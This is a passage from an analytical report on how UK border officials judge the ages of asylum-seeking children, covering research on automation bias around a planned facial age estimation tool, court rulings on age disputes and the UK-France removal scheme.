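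Dorling reports that the inspection found officers lacked cultural awareness and relied on generic physical characteristics, and that some young people felt pressured into signing a document stating that they were adults. The last finding weakens the adult decisions that look safest, those in which the person admitted to being an adult. An admission made under pressure from an official, hours after a sea crossing, is poor evidence of age. This is presumably one reason why councils can reconsider the age of people who have signed such a statement.

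Young people have described similar problems to the charities in the Refugee and Migrant Children's Consortium. They reported that officers told them they were too tall or too hairy to be children, that nobody provided the right interpreter, and that officials made mistakes when converting dates of birth to the Gregorian calendar. A 16-year-old from Sudan, whom the report calls Samuel, slept on the floor before being interviewed through a remote interpreter who spoke a different Arabic dialect. The Red Cross in France already knew him as a child. Officials had taken the phone of another boy, called Edris, and refused to let him show them the pictures of his identity documents on it. He then spent three months in a hotel for adults. Councils accepted both boys' claimed ages without a full assessment.

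The charities chose these cases and the Home Office's account is missing, so the cases cannot show how common such failures are. But an age estimate from a photograph would not have fixed any of them, because it can't translate a dialect, convert a date or retrieve a picture from a confiscated phone. A low estimate might have made officers hesitate, but a high one would have given them another reason not to look at the documents.

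### Why officers seldom learn the outcome

When a council concludes that someone is a child, the officers who classed that person as an adult could find out what misled them, but the inspectors found that they rarely did. Bolt describes "a surprising lack of curiosity" about overturned decisions and a prevailing view that officers could learn nothing from later assessments because the two processes were too different.

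Social workers have far more time and information than the officers who make the first decision, but both are judging the same person's age. The later assessment is useful because it brings in evidence that the officers did not have. If a council finds that a boy is 16 after two officers judged him to be significantly over 18, the officers can check which feature persuaded them, such as facial hair, a deep voice or a confident manner. If the same feature turns up in twenty overturned decisions, the training should change.

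Officers also cannot learn from cases that nobody reopens. According to the Refugee and Migrant Children's Consortium, Home Office guidance tells staff in asylum accommodation to refer someone whose age the department has already assessed only if the person is childlike, highly vulnerable or not behaving like an adult. The charities say staff take this to mean they should never make a referral. They also say children get no information about how to contact a council, although current Home Office guidance requires a letter explaining this. Charities therefore find many of the children by visiting hotels and detention centres, and how many they find depends partly on how many visits they can afford. Some children end up in immigration detention, including 94 under a scheme with France, according to Human Trafficking Search's *94 children mistakenly sent to detention under UK-France migration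 scheme*.

A fall in the overturn rate would be hard to interpret. Suppose half as many people got a second assessment, and the share of children among them stayed the same. The overturn rate would fall from 17% to about 9%, even though officers had made just as many mistakes. If the Home Office introduces the software in 2027 and the rate then falls, the software may have prevented errors, or it may have discouraged people from challenging them. The number of reassessments would help distinguish these explanations, so it matters as much as the number of reversals.

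The Home Office accepted all eight of the inspection's recommendations, which covered training, guidance, quality checks, resources and communication. Norris (2026) repeated that acceptance in *Asylum*, a parliamentary answer given in April, nine months after the inspection report. The department now records both first and latest outcomes, so it is at least possible to trace a decision through to its reversal, which the charities had been requesting for more than a decade.

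### When the second assessment is wrong

Bolt considered social workers' assessments more careful and thorough than border officers' decisions, but "still not guaranteed to get it right". The errors do not necessarily cancel out. For instance, some of the 326 may be adults who got the benefit of the doubt.

A simple formula shows how much this could matter. Let *q* be the true share of children among people reassessed, *m* the share of children whom the second assessors wrongly class as adults, and *w* the share of adults whom they wrongly class as children. Then:

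share they report as children = q(1 − m) + (1 − q)w

The reported share of children among the 572 people is 57%. Nobody has measured the assessors' error rates, so the rates used here are invented. If the assessors misjudge 5% of children and 20% of adults, the true share, *q*, is about 49%, or 282 children. If they misjudge 20% of children and 5% of adults, *q* is about 69%, or 397 children. In both cases, border officials would have classed hundreds of children as adults in six months.

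Two court rulings show that second assessments can also overstate someone's age. In November 2025 the Upper Tribunal, which hears many challenges to age assessments, ruled on the case of ALK, an asylum seeker from Darfur in Sudan. Two social workers from the National Age Assessment Board had met ALK five times and written more than 90 pages, concluding that he was born in 2004. The tribunal found that he was born in 2008 and was 17. According to Doughty Street Chambers' *National Age Assessment Board Decision quashed in landmark judgment*, this was thought to be the first judgment against a decision by the board.

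The judge found the assessment "flawed in various fundamental respects". The social workers had called his identity documents forged without evidence. They accused him of lying because of inconsistent dates of birth in earlier official interviews, despite problems with translation and transcription. They also decided that he was born in 2004 partly because their research suggested that his village was destroyed that year, without considering that people might have rebuilt it by 2008. Even the Home Office's lawyer accepted at the hearing that the social workers' point about his wisdom teeth deserved no significant weight.

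All sides agreed that ALK looked young. His appearance was a good guide to his age, but in 90 pages of reasoning the social workers reached the wrong conclusion. More information makes an assessment better only if the assessors weigh it properly, and a long report can make a weak conclusion look well supported. The judge found evidence from professionals who had worked with ALK over time, including Refugee Council staff, more helpful.

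A week later the tribunal quashed another of the board's assessments, this one of a young Afghan called SS. He did not know his date of birth when he arrived in October 2022, and gave officials a random date that made him 17. Nobody disputed then that he was a child. The tribunal later found that the board was wrong about his age, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Upper Tribunal gives judgment in one of the first successful challenges*.

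Two judgments are too few to show how often the board is wrong, and both accounts come from a barristers' chambers that reports its members' successes. But social workers disagree in other cases too. According to the Refugee and Migrant Children's Consortium, in 14% of the board's assessments, a council had already accepted that the person was a child before the Home Office ordered the assessment.

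The official overturn figures do not include court rulings like these, because the Home Office has no judicial review data from its new casework system. If officers and then the board both found someone to be an adult, the officers' decision could still be counted among the 246 apparently correct ones even after a judge had ruled that the person was a child.

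## Whether officers correct the software or follow it

The Home Office's plan depends on officers reliably catching the software's errors near age 18. Under the Home Office guide, officers would "test their judgement against an estimate with known limits to its accuracy" and would always make the decision themselves. The department told Lighthouse Reports that the software "does not overrule human judgement". Anna Bacciarelli, a researcher at Human Rights Watch, found little reassurance in this, because people tend to trust a computer's decision over their own judgement. The Refugee and Migrant Children's Consortium accepts that the software could help with initial age decisions, but it too warns that officers may give the output too much weight, according to EIN's *Report warns of risks in using AI facial age estimation*.

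In Human Rights Watch's open letter *UK: Home Office Should Halt AI Experiment on Children Seeking Asylum*, sixty-three organisations asked the department how officers would take the results into account. The guide does not specify whether an officer would record a view before seeing the estimate, or whether both officers who must agree that someone is an adult would see it.

### Following a computer and ignoring it

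*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. According to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), this can lead to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong output despite evidence against it. For example, an officer might class a boy as an adult because the software estimates his age at 23, even though his account of school points to 16. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, as when an officer doesn't question a man of 25 because the software estimates his age at 17.

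Officers may also have a related habit of accepting an output when it fits what they already believe. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this "selective adherence" in their 2022 paper on public-sector decisions. An officer who already thinks a tall, bearded teenager is an adult might treat a high estimate as proof but blame a low one on the lighting. According to Biometric Update, the charity Humans for Rights Network told The Guardian that the plan's real purpose is to back up decisions that class children as adults. That motive is hard to prove, but selective adherence could lead officers to use the software this way even if nobody planned it.

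People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice, which is known as algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. The cadets' training may have made them less deferential, but it did not seem to make them more willing to accept correct advice.

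### What people do when they see an algorithm's answer

Most of the experiments with faces concern face matching, in which people decide whether two photographs show the same person. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018) reports three experiments modelled on passport control. Each pair of faces came with an on-screen label of "same", "different" or "unresolved". Most labels were right, but participants' accuracy fell consistently when one was wrong. The labels influenced people even though the researchers had asked people to ignore them, according to *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*.

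Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested the effect of such labels by analysing the answers of 343 volunteers to 12 difficult pairs of faces. One group saw no labels. The others saw "same person" or "different people" above each pair and were told that a human or a computer had made that decision. The researchers balanced the labels so that they gave no real information. Volunteers nevertheless mistook different people for the same person in 25% of cases after a "same" label and 17% after a "different" label. They could tell faces apart about as well as the group without labels, but the labels changed how much similarity they required before answering "same". If age estimates work in the same way, an officer who sees "23" might look at a teenager just as carefully but need less evidence to conclude that he is an adult.

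*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) found that good advice can help people match faces, in an experiment with 129 participants and 78 pairs of faces. Participants gave an answer, saw a simulated recognition system's answer, and could then change their own. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 65% to 79%, but copying the system every time would have raised it to 92%. The published counts imply that when participants were wrong and the system was right, they switched only about half the time. On the pairs the system got wrong, accuracy fell by between 31% and 45%, depending on how long participants had seen the faces, because many changed correct answers to wrong ones.

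Other face-matching studies found the same shortfall. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, report that in their earlier work, people assisted by a system did worse than the system alone because they overturned its correct answers, missed its errors or did both. In Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, the system made no errors, and no participant matched its accuracy.

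Seeing the system's answer also made people more confident in their own answers. In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, the share of answers that people called "definite" rose from 34% to 44%, and most of those answers were right. Because the border test requires strong signs of adulthood, an estimate could change the outcome by making an officer more confident, even if the officer's view of which age is more likely stays the same.

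The recognition systems in these experiments were much better at the task than the people using them, and people who rely on a system that is right 92% of the time will usually benefit. Age estimation software may give far worse advice about people close to 18. With a cut-off age of 18, most 16-year-olds photographed in conditions like those at the US border would be worse off if officers followed Cognitec's software.

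*Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) reports the experiment closest to the Home Office's plan. In it, 1,058 people guessed ages from photographs online, most of them with help from a model. People working alone were wrong by 10.0 years on average, the model by 8.5, and people who saw the model's estimate by 8.4. These errors are large partly because the test included many older faces. An officer is supposed to correct the software when the officer's guess is fairly accurate and the software's is not. In such cases in the experiment, however, seeing the model's estimate increased people's average error by 1.1 years.

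Evidence about officials is mixed. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* cites research in which police followed incorrect advice from an algorithm, even though their task was to oversee it and they were free to disregard it. US judges regularly departed from algorithmic advice, but usually for the worse. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that staff at a US child-maltreatment hotline were less likely to follow computed risk scores when the scores were wrong, even though overriding a recommendation required a supervisor's approval. These staff could compare the score with what a caller had told them, whereas an officer at a port may have little more to go on than a face and a short conversation.

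### How well people and software judge age

People are poor at judging strangers' ages. In *Two sources of bias explain errors in facial age estimation* (Clifford, Watson and White, 2018), 84 people judged 3,948 passport photographs of people of varied ages and were wrong by about eight years on average. Their estimates were strongly biased towards the age of the previous face. If officers have the same bias, a 17-year-old seen after several men in their thirties may seem older than one seen after other teenagers.

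Young adults are especially likely to seem older than they are. In *Your ID, please?*, 68 observers judged women aged 18 to 21, some of whom wore makeup or a face mask. On average, 78% of the observers overestimated a woman's age by more than a year, and 12% were accurate to within a year. *Are estimates of faces' ages less accurate when they wear sunglasses* also found that people tend to overestimate unfamiliar young adults' ages by several years.

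Medical knowledge may not help much in judging age. *The Challenges of Identifying and Classifying Child Sexual Abuse Material* describes a study in which forensic pathologists, paediatricians and gynaecologists judged from sexual images whether physically mature females were under 18. They did no better than lay people, and both groups did badly. Immigration officers meet the person and can ask questions, so tests with photographs may understate their skill.

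In *A new framework for facial age estimation in humans and AIs*, Ganel, Mazuz and colleagues (2026) compared 30 students with ten freely available models on photographs of 240 people. They concluded that the models did better on young and middle-aged adults, while people did better on those over 70. But all the faces were of white people aged 20 to 79, so the comparison is weak evidence about a 17-year-old from Sudan.

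The researchers' main measure of error is the average distance between each estimate of a face and the mean of all the estimates for that face, so it measures how closely the models agree, not how close they are to the person's true age. If three models estimate that a 20-year-old is 25, 26 and 27, the mean is 26 and the average distance from it is only 0.67 years, although every estimate is at least five years too high. The researchers measure that overestimate separately, as bias.

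### Whether people and software misjudge the same faces

A second opinion can reveal a mistake only if it is right where the first one is wrong. Suppose an officer working alone would mistake 10 out of 100 children for adults, and the software would mistake 30. If their errors were independent, the software would be right about 7 of the 10 children the officer misjudged. If both tended to misjudge the same mature-looking faces, it might be right about only one or two.

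People and software both tend to overestimate the ages of young adults. Ganel, Mazuz and colleagues found that eight of ten models overestimated the ages of people aged 20 to 39, with an average bias across all ten of about two years. Earlier studies that they cite found that people overestimate young adults' ages by about four years. *Biases in human perception of facial age are present and more exaggerated* (Ganel, Sofer and Goodale, 2022) found that software shared human biases and had them more strongly, though models have improved since. Howard and colleagues suggest that similar facial features may cause both human and machine errors in face matching, which would make some of the machine's errors hard for people to notice.

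People and software both tend to overestimate age, but they don't always misjudge the same individuals. Chu and colleagues trained a simple program to combine each person's guess with the model's estimate. When people had seen the model's estimate as a single number, combining the two reduced the average error from 8.4 to 7.1 years. People's guesses therefore contained useful information that the model's estimates did not, but people had not combined the two as well as they could have. The gain was not reliable, since the same method did slightly worse than people's own guesses in another version of the test. A second software product might add less than a person does, because the ten models that Ganel, Mazuz and colleagues tested were trained on largely overlapping sets of photographs.

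### When two officers see the same number

The two-officer rule is a stronger safeguard if the officers make different mistakes, but if both see the same estimate, one software error can mislead them both.

Suppose each officer has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a child to be clearly an adult, and the two officers' errors are independent. They would both be wrong about 10 children in every 1,000. Now suppose both officers see an estimate, which is well above 18 for 30% of the children. After a high estimate, each officer's chance of error is 24%, and after a lower one it is 4%. If the officers' errors are otherwise independent, the chance that both are wrong is:

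0.3 × 0.24² + 0.7 × 0.04² = 0.018

Each officer is still wrong 10% of the time, but both are now wrong about the same 18 children in every 1,000. The last column of the table shows the result if the estimates also make each officer more accurate.

| | No estimate | Shared estimate, same individual accuracy | Shared estimate, better individual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer's error rate after a high estimate | n/a | 24% | 22% |
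| Officer's error rate after a lower estimate | n/a | 4% | 2% |
| Officer's overall error rate | 10% | 10% | 8% |
| Children whom both officers class as adults, per 1,000 | 10 | 18 | 15 |

In the last column, the software reduces each officer's errors by a fifth but increases the number of children whom both class as adults by about half. A trial that measured officers one at a time would count this as a success. More generally, the chance that both officers are wrong is:

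p² + h(1 − h)d²

Here *p* is each officer's overall error rate, *h* is the share of children with a high estimate, and *d* is the difference between an officer's error rates after high and lower estimates. Accurate estimates can reduce the first term by helping each officer make fewer errors. The second term grows as the same estimate influences the officers more strongly.

These figures are invented. Even without software, the two officers' errors are not fully independent, because both see the same beard, clothes and exhaustion. The chance that both are wrong without software is therefore probably higher than *p*², and the software might increase it by a smaller proportion. A shared estimate could also help officers agree about people who are adults, which is part of what the Home Office wants.

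Existing guidance requires the second officer to have at least as much information as the first, so both would probably see the software's estimate. Hiding the estimate from the second officer would not be enough if the first officer passed on a conclusion based on it. In the experiment by Howard and colleagues, labels that supposedly came from a human influenced volunteers as much as labels from a computer. To keep their judgements independent, both officers would have to record a view before either saw the estimate or heard the other's view.

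### Order, display, time pressure and reasons

The phrase "test their judgement" implies that officers would form a view before seeing the estimate. This may be sensible, but it is weak protection by itself. All the participants in the study by Hua and colleagues answered before they saw the system's answer, and many still gave up correct answers. In the age-guessing experiment, people who guessed first and then revised were off by 8.5 years on average, compared with 8.4 for those who saw the estimate from the start.

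How sure people are beforehand seems to matter more. Hua and colleagues found that when the system got a pair wrong, people switched to its answer 33% of the time if they had been guessing, but only 6.7% of the time if they had felt certain. Officers would often consult the software when they were unsure, which is when they would be most open to influence. Recording an officer's view before they see the estimate would at least show how often the estimate changed their mind, and in which direction.

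How software displays its result can also affect people's judgement. Mueller and colleagues gave some participants a similarity score and others only a yes-or-no answer. Both groups were equally accurate, but those who saw only yes or no leaned towards "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs. Officers who see only "over 18" could become overconfident in the same way.

Chu and colleagues found some support for showing a range of ages. People who saw one were wrong by 8.0 years on average, and the range did not significantly harm those whose own guess was better than the model's. But its advantage over a single number was not statistically significant. The range covered only the model's three most likely ages, such as 27 to 29, which is much narrower than the model's usual error. To be useful to officers, a range would have to show how far estimates for similar people and photographs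 are from the true ages. Coloured maps of the parts of the face that influenced the model did not significantly improve accuracy. Even random maps that highlighted the background did not significantly reduce people's trust in the estimate.

Time pressure, which officers on the coast often face, makes people rely more on software. Hua and colleagues showed each pair of faces for two, five or ten seconds. People changed their answer on 17.7% of pairs shown for two seconds and 14.8% of those shown for ten, and the advice improved their accuracy most when they had the least time. When the system was wrong, accuracy fell more at two and five seconds than at ten, but this difference was not statistically significant, and the system made only two errors at each speed. People can also rely more on software when the task is harder. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm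 decisions* found that an algorithm's answers influenced people more when masks covered the faces. Judging whether someone is 17 or 19 is also difficult, even with the whole face visible.

Officers may defer less to the software if they have to answer for their decisions. Research cited in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that social accountability reduces automation bias. The effect could depend on which decisions officers have to explain. Agreeing with the estimate would be easier if they had to write reasons only when they disagreed. If they had to justify every decision that someone is an adult with evidence other than the estimate, they could not just repeat the number. But officers seldom hear when a later assessment overturns their decision, so even conscientious officers would have little chance to learn which estimates to distrust.

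## How a wrong age decision can be challenged, and how that route can close

If officers wrongly class a child as an adult, the child, or a charity or lawyer acting for them, can ask a council for a new assessment, produce new evidence or go to court. They often have only days to act. The cases described here involve only human decisions.

### Getting a second assessment

Many of those classed as adults live in Home Office accommodation. Under the Home Office's *Standard Operating Procedure* (2026), published in June, the company that runs the accommodation must contact the department's Age Dispute Resolution Team whenever a resident says they are a child. The team checks whether anyone has already decided the person's age and aims to reply within 24 hours, excluding weekends. Who then contacts the council depends on what the team and the company find.

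| Situation | Who contacts the council |
|---|---|
| No officer has made an initial age decision | The company, within 24 hours where possible |
| Officers classed the person as an adult, but the company's staff have concerns or someone has made further representations | The company, within 24 hours where possible |
| Officers classed the person as an adult, nobody has made further representations, and staff have no concerns | The young person, or a lawyer whom they may have to find themselves |

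A child who looks older than they are could easily end up without a referral, because the features that misled the officers may also mislead the company's staff. The company then only has to give the child the council's contact details or suggest finding a lawyer. A charity needs the young person's written consent to find out what the Home Office has on record, but anyone can alert a council immediately about an urgent concern.

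The rules for immigration detention are stricter. Under the Home Office's *Interim operational instruction 07/2026* (2026), staff must treat any claim to be under 18 as an immediate safeguarding issue. They have two hours to inform managers and the Home Office, and three hours to assess the person's welfare and open a care plan, which they must review every 72 hours. If the Home Office has already classed a detainee as an adult and the detainee takes the dispute to a council, staff must reopen the case. Detainees in England can see a duty lawyer while their age is unresolved.

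None of these deadlines applies to the decision about age itself, which officials need only make "urgently". That decision may also begin with Home Office staff judging the person's appearance and demeanour again, the same method that may have produced the mistake.

### New evidence

Proof of age often turns up late, for instance when a relative sends an identity card. Home Office guidance requires officials to review an age decision if there is a "realistic prospect" that the new information, together with what they already have, could change the result. Evidence against an initial age decision goes to the Home Office, and evidence against a fuller assessment goes to the council or board that carried it out.

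The body that made a wrong age decision also decides whether to reconsider it, and it may refuse. Doughty Street Chambers' *Council unlawfully refused to reconsider Afghan asylum seeker's age* describes a young man who showed officials a photograph of his Afghan identity document. Derby City Council decided from his appearance and demeanour that he was "clearly an adult". He later got the original document from relatives in Afghanistan, but the council would not reconsider until the High Court quashed its refusal.

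A young person who waits for evidence can also lose the stronger form of court challenge, in which the judge decides how old they are. In *The King on the application of XVR v Secretary of State* (Norton-Taylor, 2026), the applicant was a Sudanese refugee who said he was born in 2006. In April 2024 the National Age Assessment Board decided that he was born in 1997. He did not challenge that decision in court, but in March 2025 he sent the board an expert report and asked it to reassess him. When it refused, he challenged the refusal. The judge held that the Upper Tribunal could decide only whether the refusal was lawful, not how old he was, because a finding on his age would let him challenge the 2024 decision through the "backdoor", long after the time limit.

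### What a court can decide

There is no right of appeal against an initial age decision, so the way to challenge one in court is by judicial review, which examines whether a public decision was lawful. Claimants must normally apply within three months. In most judicial reviews, judges do not replace the authority's view of the facts with their own. A council's age assessment is an exception because the Supreme Court held, in a 2009 case against Croydon council, that age is an objective fact the court must decide for itself. The question the court considers now depends on the decision being challenged.

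| Decision under challenge | What the court asks |
|---|---|
| Age assessment by a council or the National Age Assessment Board | How old is the person? |
| Refusal to reassess someone on new evidence | Was the refusal lawful? |
| Detention as an adult | Was the person in fact a child? |
| Removal to France as an adult | Was it reasonable to treat the person as an adult? |
| Refusal to recognise a trafficking victim, where treating them as an adult affected the result | Was the person in fact an adult? |

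Challenges to council assessments start in the High Court, which usually passes them to the Upper Tribunal for a hearing on the facts. The Upper Tribunal ruled in *R (on the application of NXP and NAN) v Secretary of State* (2026) that challenges to the board's assessments must start in the Tribunal and be brought against the home secretary. At a hearing on age, neither side has to prove its case. An Upper Tribunal judge said in another case that the person claiming to be a child gets any benefit of the doubt, and that appearance and demeanour are "notoriously unreliable" and cannot be the only basis for a finding.

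This is the most thorough check available, but it is slow. The young woman known as NXP filed her claim on 30 May 2025, six days before she would have turned 18 by the birth date she gave. NAN filed in December 2024, when he was 16 by his own account. By the April 2026 ruling, both were adults even by their claimed dates of birth, and the Tribunal had not yet held the hearings to decide their ages. Councils looked after both in the meantime. The law firm Duncan Lewis reports that another client, AWT, was 19 when he won a finding in January 2026 that he had been a child on arrival.

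While a challenge to an age decision is pending, a court can order the council to treat the person as a child, which is known as interim relief. In December 2025 the Court of Appeal held in *Derby City Council v UYR, R (on the application of)* (Zacaroli, 2025) that the young person first needs to show only that there is a serious issue to be tried. The court then weighs the harm to a child wrongly treated as an adult against the cost to the council and the risk of housing an adult with children. The Court of Appeal rejected Derby's argument for a higher threshold, a "strong prima facie case", partly because judges in these cases will eventually decide the person's age themselves and so need not defer to the council.

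UYR, from Ethiopia, said he was 15 when he arrived in March 2025. Social workers from Bedford, and then Derby, judged him clearly an adult after brief assessments. The Home Office moved him to adult accommodation near Manchester, where he collapsed and went to hospital. A nurse thought he looked very young and alerted Manchester City Council, which placed him in foster care without knowing about the earlier assessments. The Court of Appeal lifted the interim order against Derby only because Manchester was already looking after him. It did not decide his age, so the case does not establish which council was right. His case reached a third council because he fell ill, rather than through a safeguard designed for that purpose.

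Courts also uphold findings that a claimant is an adult. In May 2026, Northern Ireland's Court of Appeal dismissed an appeal by an asylum seeker whom Manchester social workers had judged to be about seven years older than he claimed, according to the Judicial Communications Office's *Court dismisses appeal on asylum age assessment* (2026). The High Court in England and Wales rejected a procedural challenge to a 2023 assessment by Cardiff council, according to Solicitors Journal's *ZHB v Cardiff City Council*.

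### Why the Supreme Court relied on individual challenges

The legal case for letting officers judge age by appearance depends on these routes of challenge. The claimant in *BF (Eritrea)* said he was 16 when he arrived in 2014. Two officers judged him to be significantly over 18, and the more senior one thought he was in his mid-twenties. Italian records gave his birth year as 1988 instead of 1998. The Home Office detained him for nearly nine months in total. Newport council's social workers twice found him to be an adult. After he sued, Newport agreed to a third, independent assessment, which accepted his claimed age, but the Home Office still disputed it.

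He argued that the policy itself was unlawful because it left a risk that officers would detain children. The Court of Appeal agreed in 2019. It put the margin of error in judging age by appearance at about five years, so in effect officers should treat someone as an adult only if that person looked at least 23, or possibly 25. The Home Office raised its threshold to 25 while it appealed.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2021. In *R (on the application of BF (Eritrea)) v Secretary of State*, Sales and Burnett (2021) compared the policy's instructions to officers with their legal duties. Under this test, a policy is unlawful if it directs officials to break the law, but not merely because they may make mistakes when following it. This policy required officers to treat children as children and adults as adults, with a generous benefit of the doubt. The judges added that a threshold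 of 23 or 25 would wrongly class many adults as children and so undermine the line Parliament had drawn at 18.

The Supreme Court reasoned that the remaining mistakes could be challenged in the courts, and found that nothing in the policy impeded access to them. The judgment does not establish that mistakes were rare, and a lower court had found the statistics too weak to show how often they happened. In practice, this remedy works only if a child in adult accommodation can find a lawyer and bring a case.

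Two parts of the judgment could matter for software. The judges called it an important safeguard that two officers should "separately" reach the same conclusion, and officers who see the same estimate are less independent of each other. The judges also suggested, without deciding, that a rule requiring officers to treat everyone who seems under 23 or 25 as a child might be unlawful. The Home Office might therefore face a legal objection if it required officers to follow a high cut-off age, but the objection would be weaker if officers used the cut-off only to decide when to disregard an estimate. No court has ruled on either point.

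### The appeal that Parliament created but nobody can use

Section 54 of the Nationality and Borders Act 2022 would let people appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, a simpler remedy than judicial review. The tribunal would decide their age, assign a date of birth and consider evidence the original assessors never saw. Its decision would bind both the Home Office and councils. The right would cover only fuller assessments under the 2022 Act, so a child whom border officers classed as an adult would still need such an assessment before appealing.

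The government had not brought the section 54 appeal into force by 2024. In an April 2026 ruling, the Upper Tribunal treated judicial review as the way to challenge the board's assessments, so the appeal was evidently still unavailable then.

Section 57 of the *Illegal Migration Act 2023* barred the section 54 appeal for people whom the Act required the government to remove, and allowed the government to remove them during a judicial review. In that review, judges could have overturned an age decision for a legal error, but not because the age was wrong. Section 57 was not in force in April 2024 either, and the Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Act 2025 appears to have repealed it.

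### The France scheme

In August 2025 the UK and France began a "one in, one out" pilot. The UK returns some people who arrive by small boat and accepts an asylum seeker from France for each person returned. The treaty excludes unaccompanied children, but a child wrongly assessed as an adult can still be removed.

Officials recorded 304 age disputes under the scheme between August 2025 and May 2026, and assessments found that 94 of the people (31%) were children. Human Trafficking Search took these figures from a letter to a minister by the head of the Independent Monitoring Boards, which inspect immigration detention. The 31% does not measure how often border officers were wrong, because some of these young people had first said they were adults, and other disputes may have been unresolved.

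JRS UK's *Age disputed children detained under the 'one-in-one-out' scheme* (2026), written with Humans for Rights Network, covers 141 age-disputed people detained under the scheme by 13 May 2026. Councils had found 64 of them to be children or had taken them into care while making inquiries. The UK had removed at least 18 of the 141 to France. Cartwright's *Children detained under 'one-in-one-out' lays bare the UK scheme's brutal reality* reports that by 24 June the count had risen to 174, with 77 recognised as children or in care and 25 removed. Nobody knows how many of the 25 were children. Some people had council assessments that the charities consider flawed, and others never managed to get legal advice.

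The Detention Forum, a network of groups that work on immigration detention, reports that the monitors found people could have just seven days to respond to notice of removal, even though some at Heathrow waited 40 days or more for an age assessment. Some left the country without ever having a lawyer. The average stay in detention was 54 days, so many people had longer than a week to act, but detention makes it hard to contact relatives for documents. JRS UK adds that duty lawyers nearly always advise by phone, so they are unlikely to notice that a client looks like a child.

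Two cases in the charities' briefing show how much depended on outside help. A boy called Eden already had a date for removal when he contacted Humans for Rights Network on 30 March 2026. The charity alerted the local council, whose staff visited a few days later and immediately took him into care. Another boy, Dawit, told officials his age within a day of being detained, but officers decided that he was significantly over 18. They continued to treat him as an adult after he produced an identity document, and he was five days from removal when he reached the charity. A council then judged him an adult after a brief assessment. He also needed a lawyer and a court, which ordered his release because of new evidence. A second council accepted his age without an assessment. Both accounts come from the charities and don't include the Home Office's side.

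The scheme's speed also raised the question of how closely judges should check its age decisions. The High Court ruled on this on 25 June 2026, in a test case brought by an asylum seeker called EXR. Solicitors Journal's *R (EXR) v Home Secretary* reports that the court would ask whether the Home Office's decision to treat someone as an adult was reasonable, not whether it was correct. Acts of Parliament require age to be decided correctly in disputes about council care and detention, but no Act does so for these removals, and a treaty or Home Office policy could not create that requirement. A wrong decision can therefore stand if officials had reasonable grounds for it. The judge also held that a finding that someone was a child, and so unlawfully detained, would not automatically invalidate the decision to remove them.

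A second ruling two weeks later made the test more demanding. Fordham (2026), in *EXR v SSHD No.2*, held that judges must scrutinise these decisions closely because the consequences for a child are so serious. The judge rejected the Home Office's argument that the public interest in an effective scheme should reduce that scrutiny, because the scheme is effective only if it also keeps children out. Claimants can rely on evidence that emerged after the decision. If the Home Office relied on a council's assessment, judges can examine for themselves whether that assessment met the Merton standards. The judge also expected that the Home Office would often need reasonable grounds for thinking someone "clearly" an adult, not just over 18. In trafficking decisions where age matters, the court checks whether the age was correct, according to Solicitors Journal's *R (EXR) v Home Office*.

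In July Cartwright reported that the pilot would run until October 2026, and that French government sources expected it to end then.

### How software could displace review

Jha's objection to the software's timing rests on the view that the initial age decision determines the protections a person gets from then on. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child made a similar point in a 2018 case against Spain, calling age determination "of fundamental importance" because protection as a child depends on it.

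About half of the people classed as adults in late 2025 had started or finished a second assessment by April 2026, so the route to a challenge is not completely closed. But the France scheme supports Jha's main point, because under it a child wrongly classed as an adult may have only days to find help. Software could make this worse in several ways, some of which have already happened without it.

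Parliament or ministers could abolish a form of review. Section 57 was an attempt to restrict review by law. On 17 September 2025, the home secretary used guidance to remove some trafficking claimants' right to have a refusal reconsidered, according to Doughty Street Chambers. The change applied to people facing removal to countries such as France. Brick Court Chambers' *One In One Out Treaty* (2026) reports that the High Court ruled the change unlawful on 10 July 2026. Neither Section 57 nor the guidance concerned AI, and the Home Office guide to the software proposes no new limit on challenges.

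Removal can also come before review. JRS UK knows of cases in which the Home Office set a removal date before a council had seen the young person. The detention instruction with its two-hour and three-hour deadlines dates from 17 August 2026, a year after the scheme began, according to the update history of UK Visas and Immigration's *Care and management of post detention age claims* (2012). Software that gives an estimate in seconds could speed up the first decision without making social workers or lawyers available any sooner. That is a prediction, and the effect would matter most in a scheme with short removal deadlines.

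Software age estimates might lead to fewer people being referred to a council. The charities say Home Office staff in detention already often fail to refer young people they do not believe. If staff in asylum accommodation knew that software had estimated someone's age at 24, they might be less concerned that the person was a child, and a busy lawyer might choose a different case. Nobody has tested this, but the experiments on computer advice make it plausible.

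Officials might use an AI age estimate to rebut later evidence. This has not happened, but an earlier human judgement can already have this effect. Cartwright reports that when officials wrongly record a person as an adult on arrival, the record can count against that person later. The "realistic prospect" test would make it easy to use an estimate in the same way, because officials weigh new evidence alongside what they already hold. A photocopied birth certificate might seem enough to reopen a case that rests on two officers' impressions, but not one that also includes an estimate of 25. In a France case, the Home Office could also cite the estimate to argue that its decision was reasonable, even if it was wrong.

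The young person might never learn that officers used the software. The Home Office guide does not say whether officers will tell people about an estimate or give them the number. Without this information, a lawyer could not point out that the photograph was poor or that the software often overestimates the ages of similar people, and would miss a low estimate that officers had disregarded, which could be strong evidence for the child. Data protection law may give some access to this information. Missing records are already a problem without AI. Some detained children told the charities that they had given their true age on arrival but found no record of it in their documents.

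### When fewer mistakes leave more children misclassified

A trial that counts only first decisions would miss all these effects. The number of children who remain classed as adults depends on both the number of wrong decisions and the share that someone later corrects:

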